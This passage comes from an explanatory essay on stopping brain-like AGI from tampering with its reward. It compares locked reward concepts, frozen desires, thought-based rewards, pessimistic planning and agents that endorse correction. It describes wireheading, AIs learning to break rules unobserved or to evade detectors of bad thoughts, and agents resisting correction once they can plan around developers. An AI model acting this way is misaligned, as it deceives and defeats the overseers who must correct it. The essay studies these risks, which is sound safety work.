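The lock keeps the person from wanting the brain signal under that description, but they can still acquire a strong desire to press a switch that triggers it. Under the learning rule for candy, the concept of candy had a value of 0.97 after five pieces, and the lock would hold the concept of the signal at 0. Suppose the person now presses a switch that triggers the signal and produces a reward of 10, while thinking about candy, the signal and the switch. The expected reward was 0.97, so the error is 9.03. With a learning rate of 0.5, candy and the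 switch each gain about 4.5, while the signal stays at 0.

The lock is therefore better at preventing a first act of tampering than at stopping a habit once the agent has found a way to tamper. Even to prevent the first act, designers would have to find every concept through which the agent could aim at reward. These might include its grader's approval, a location in its memory, and any new concept it forms later. Designers can already make a rough attempt with current tools. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader, which somewhat reduced its reward.

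### Too much learning and too little

Designers could go further and stop rewards from changing the agent's desires at all. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes two kinds of learning. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates their world-model, while someone who tries a new hobby and loves it acquires a new desire. An AI needs to keep learning about the world to do anything important, but its designers could switch off updates to its desires or limit them to certain situations.

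In one version, designers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world-model, manually assign it a very high value, and keep all other desires too weak to compete with it. Byrnes proposed this in 2023 and has since grown more pessimistic about it. He thinks freezing an agent's desires would not necessarily make it much less capable. An agent that relied on planning could manage without new desires, while one that relied on learned habits would lose more ability.

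Byrnes argues that updating an agent's desires too much or too little is dangerous. The more its desires change to fit its reward function, the more it will exploit the function's mistakes, for example by wireheading. Designers can try to limit this change, but the whole learning algorithm pushes the agent's desires toward the reward function.

If the updates stop early, the agent keeps whatever desires it has by then. These could depend on the order of its experiences, details of its training environment, or even the random numbers its training began with. This makes the agent harder to predict than a pure reward maximiser, because people can read a maximiser's reward function and ask what would score well. Byrnes still calls the problem minor, partly because people could make some guesses about what the agent would do.

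Byrnes considers it much worse that concepts change as an agent learns. Suppose designers build an AI to do what they want while it still assumes that people's wishes are consistent. It later learns that people's wishes conflict and change over time. It still has the same desire, but it's no longer clear what would satisfy it. Such a change could come without warning. In another of his examples, an AI serves people faithfully for seven years, then reads a philosophy book that persuades it that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above rocks.

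People usually judge an unfamiliar case by thinking about it from several angles and noticing how they feel, which amounts to consulting their innate reward function repeatedly. Byrnes thinks this makes "human flourishing" seem a more reliable guide than it is. For a person, the phrase is nearly a synonym for "good", so asking whether something counts as flourishing draws on all their moral feelings. A machine that has only learned how people use the phrase doesn't have those feelings.

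One reader objects that language models such as Claude already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions that must come from their training. The reader also thinks people learn much of their morality from culture. Utilitarian concern for distant strangers, for example, would have made sense to few people before the eighteenth century, yet some now feel it deeply. Byrnes anticipates part of this objection, arguing that a language model can judge a science-fiction scenario because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. The scenario is therefore not really new to the model, whereas no story could have prepared an ancient Egyptian for today's world.

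The examples from Claude show that a system can extend moral concepts without an inborn conscience, at least within the range of things people have written about. They don't show how it would behave beyond that range, where a frozen desire is most likely to go wrong. Researchers disagree about how bad the failure would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect gradual mistakes or a future less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

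Byrnes doubts that stopping training early would leave an AI with the right desires. Stopping early can improve an ordinary machine learning program, because it often learns a simple, useful pattern first and the quirks of its data later. But an AI in training would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the annoyance that follows getting caught is so easy to connect with the penalty. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong lesson. Byrnes thinks any pause has to be selective, and his model for this is human compassion.

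### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Almost every reward function that engineers have written depends only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. Byrnes calls such functions "behaviorist" and believes they would always lead a brain-like AGI to scheme. They reward an agent that lies without getting caught as if it were honest. He thinks a safe reward function would also have to depend on what the agent is thinking, although he does not think this would be enough.

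Byrnes illustrates the difference with a story about Omega, an all-powerful being. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that will put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that nothing there can ever affect him. In return, Omega will protect 100,000 people from HIV. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes would press the button. The offers get worse each day, and he would refuse the one on the tenth day, when the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and his spouse would get a small bubble tea in return.

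If an AI in a laboratory breaks a minor rule, isn't caught, and gets what it wanted, its reward function registers only the benefit. The AI learns that breaking rules unobserved is a good idea, and moves on to bigger violations. Byrnes could also get away with pressing the button every time, but he would not learn the same lesson. When he thinks about the aliens' suffering, he immediately feels bad, and he regards this feeling as a real negative reward. The thought alone triggers it, without him seeing or hearing an alien.

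Byrnes proposes, in what he calls a simplified explanation, that the brainstem contains inborn detectors for human faces, voices and touch. These train a second, learned detector that responds to the thought of a person. The learned detector updates only when the inborn detectors find someone present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts. In his account, people therefore learn compassion around others and keep it when they are alone.

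The basic learning rule shows why the pause is needed. Suppose the learned detector responds to the thought of a suffering friend with a strength of 0.9, and the inborn detectors give a signal of 0 because the friend is elsewhere. With a learning rate of 0.5, each such thought would halve the response. After five thoughts it would be about 0.03, and the person would hardly care what happened to the friend. With a learning rate of 0, the response stays at 0.9.

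A pause can also keep a mistake from being corrected. If just thinking of a spider causes a surge of fear, the fear can confirm itself, and thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not change it. Some people need carefully planned exposure therapy.

The reader who defended language models also raises a larger doubt by pointing out that people lived alongside slaves for thousands of years, saw them suffer every day, and mostly did not object. So even if Byrnes is right about how compassion works, copying the mechanism would not guarantee that an AI would care about everyone its designers wanted it to. Most of the moral improvement since then may have come from argument and culture.

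Rewarding an AI for its thoughts can also make it more dangerous. Curiosity is one such reward, and an AI curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. To reward good motives, designers need a way to read the agent's thoughts. Byrnes expects many such schemes to fail, citing Yudkowsky's argument that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

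### Planning for the worst case

A sufficiently cautious agent might want reward and still leave its reward channel alone. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that collects the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that plan. When another policy looks much better than its own cautious plan, the agent may hand the decision to a mentor, who could be a person.

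Each world-model also predicts reward, so this caution extends to the agent's theories about where reward comes from. Cohen's example of the magic box and camera illustrates this. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera reads. Honest work earns 0.6 per step under either hypothesis. If the agent stops working and holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it gets 0.1 under the box hypothesis and 1 under the camera hypothesis. The table gives average rewards over a long period.

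| Plan | Box hypothesis true | Camera hypothesis true | Ordinary average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hold up the paper forever | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| Try the paper once, then keep whichever plan paid more | Just under 0.6 | 1 | About 0.64 | Just under 0.6 |

An ordinary reward maximiser tries the paper because it has little to lose and a great deal to gain. The pessimistic agent works honestly because it would lose a little reward by trying the paper if the box hypothesis were true. It would behave the same way if the probabilities were reversed. It would tamper only if it gave the box hypothesis a probability below 5 per cent, because it would then stop considering that hypothesis. As long as it never tries the paper, both hypotheses fit its experience equally well and their relative probabilities stay the same.

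Cohen and Hutter prove a more general result about any event that has never happened, provided the agent's world-models are complex enough to recognise it. Tampering for the first time could be such an event. For every accurate world-model, the agent also considers a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience before the event can rule out the twin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and avoids the event. The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

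(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here β is the share of belief that the agent's set must cover, w is the probability the agent gave the true world-model at the start, and c is the probability of the twin relative to the true model. If w and c are both 0.01, β must be 0.999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent.

The designers do not have to describe the event, or even think of it, which is a great advantage when nobody can list all the ways to tamper. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less. But Cohen and Hutter have no practical way to run it on complex problems, and the theorem offers no protection once the event has happened, for example if a fault has already raised the reward.

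Such an agent would also avoid unprecedented good events, unless its mentor acted first. Byrnes wants AGI to carry out plans that nobody has tried, because he sees no other way to compete with rogue AIs, which would not be limited in this way. The caution would be easier to accept for someone who did not expect that competition, or who thought people could supply the new ideas.

### Wanting to be corrected

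Byrnes pictures credit assignment as a "demon" that most agents would have a reason to sabotage. An agent that liked the demon and wanted it to continue would leave it alone. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he suggests two ways to produce this attitude. Designers could find a reward function that leads the agent to value the demon's work, or locate the agent's concept of "the demon continuing to edit unperturbed" and set its value very high by hand. He suspects both would require better tools for reading an agent's thoughts.

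People accept only some changes to what they care about. Byrnes would not mind if his taste in ice cream shifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. An AI that accepted changes only to its minor tastes would be of little use to designers who had given it the wrong goals.

Endorsement can also lead to too much updating. An agent that welcomes every edit will welcome the ones that teach it to exploit its reward function. It would have no reason to protect its good values by avoiding a flattering answer or an addictive reward. And an agent that wanted its present training to continue might resist designers who wanted to replace that training with something better. Designers would need an agent that wants people to stay in charge of its training, which is a more complicated desire and depends on another concept that could change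 as the agent learns.

A brain-like agent's values begin at random, so it cannot have the attitude its designers want from the start, even if they know what that attitude is. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for safety. Early in training, people are safe because the agent is not competent enough to interfere with its updates, though it would if it could. Once it can interfere, they are safe only if it has already come to endorse the updates.

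The danger is that an agent will become able to resist correction before it is willing to accept it. Developers currently correct a badly behaved AI by switching it off, changing something and training it again. Byrnes expects this method to work well for years and then fail, perhaps suddenly, because an agent that can plan around its programmers will treat their corrections as obstacles. Until it resisted, developers could learn little about what it wanted from its good behaviour.

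A secure reward channel and tools for reading an agent's concepts are more useful together than alone. The secure channel delays the point at which the agent can interfere with its training, and developers might use the tools to find out before then whether it endorses that training. They can't use either one to predict how capable the agent will be next month.

The table matches each option to the premise it targets in Byrnes's argument that an agent could want to change itself. No option targets the premise that an agent can plan only for things it has a concept of, and the self-unaware oracle depends on that premise.

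| Option | Premise it targets | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Self-unaware oracle | The world-model can include the agent's internals | The system may work out that it exists |
| Scientist AI | Credit assignment can attach value to a concept of those internals | Users can turn it into an agent |
| Protected reward channel | The agent has a way to act on the setting | A capable agent may get past the barrier or manipulate people |
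| Reward concept locked at neutral | Credit assignment can attach value to that concept | The value can go to a neighbouring concept |
| Paused updates to desires | Credit assignment can attach value to that concept | The remaining desires may misfire when concepts change |
| Rewards that depend on thoughts | Credit assignment can attach value to that concept | The agent may learn thoughts that the detector misses |
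| Worst-case planning | None, since the agent may want reward but avoids untried ways to get it | No practical version exists for complex problems |
| Endorsement of training | None, since the agent could interfere but prefers not to | The ability to interfere may come before the endorsement |
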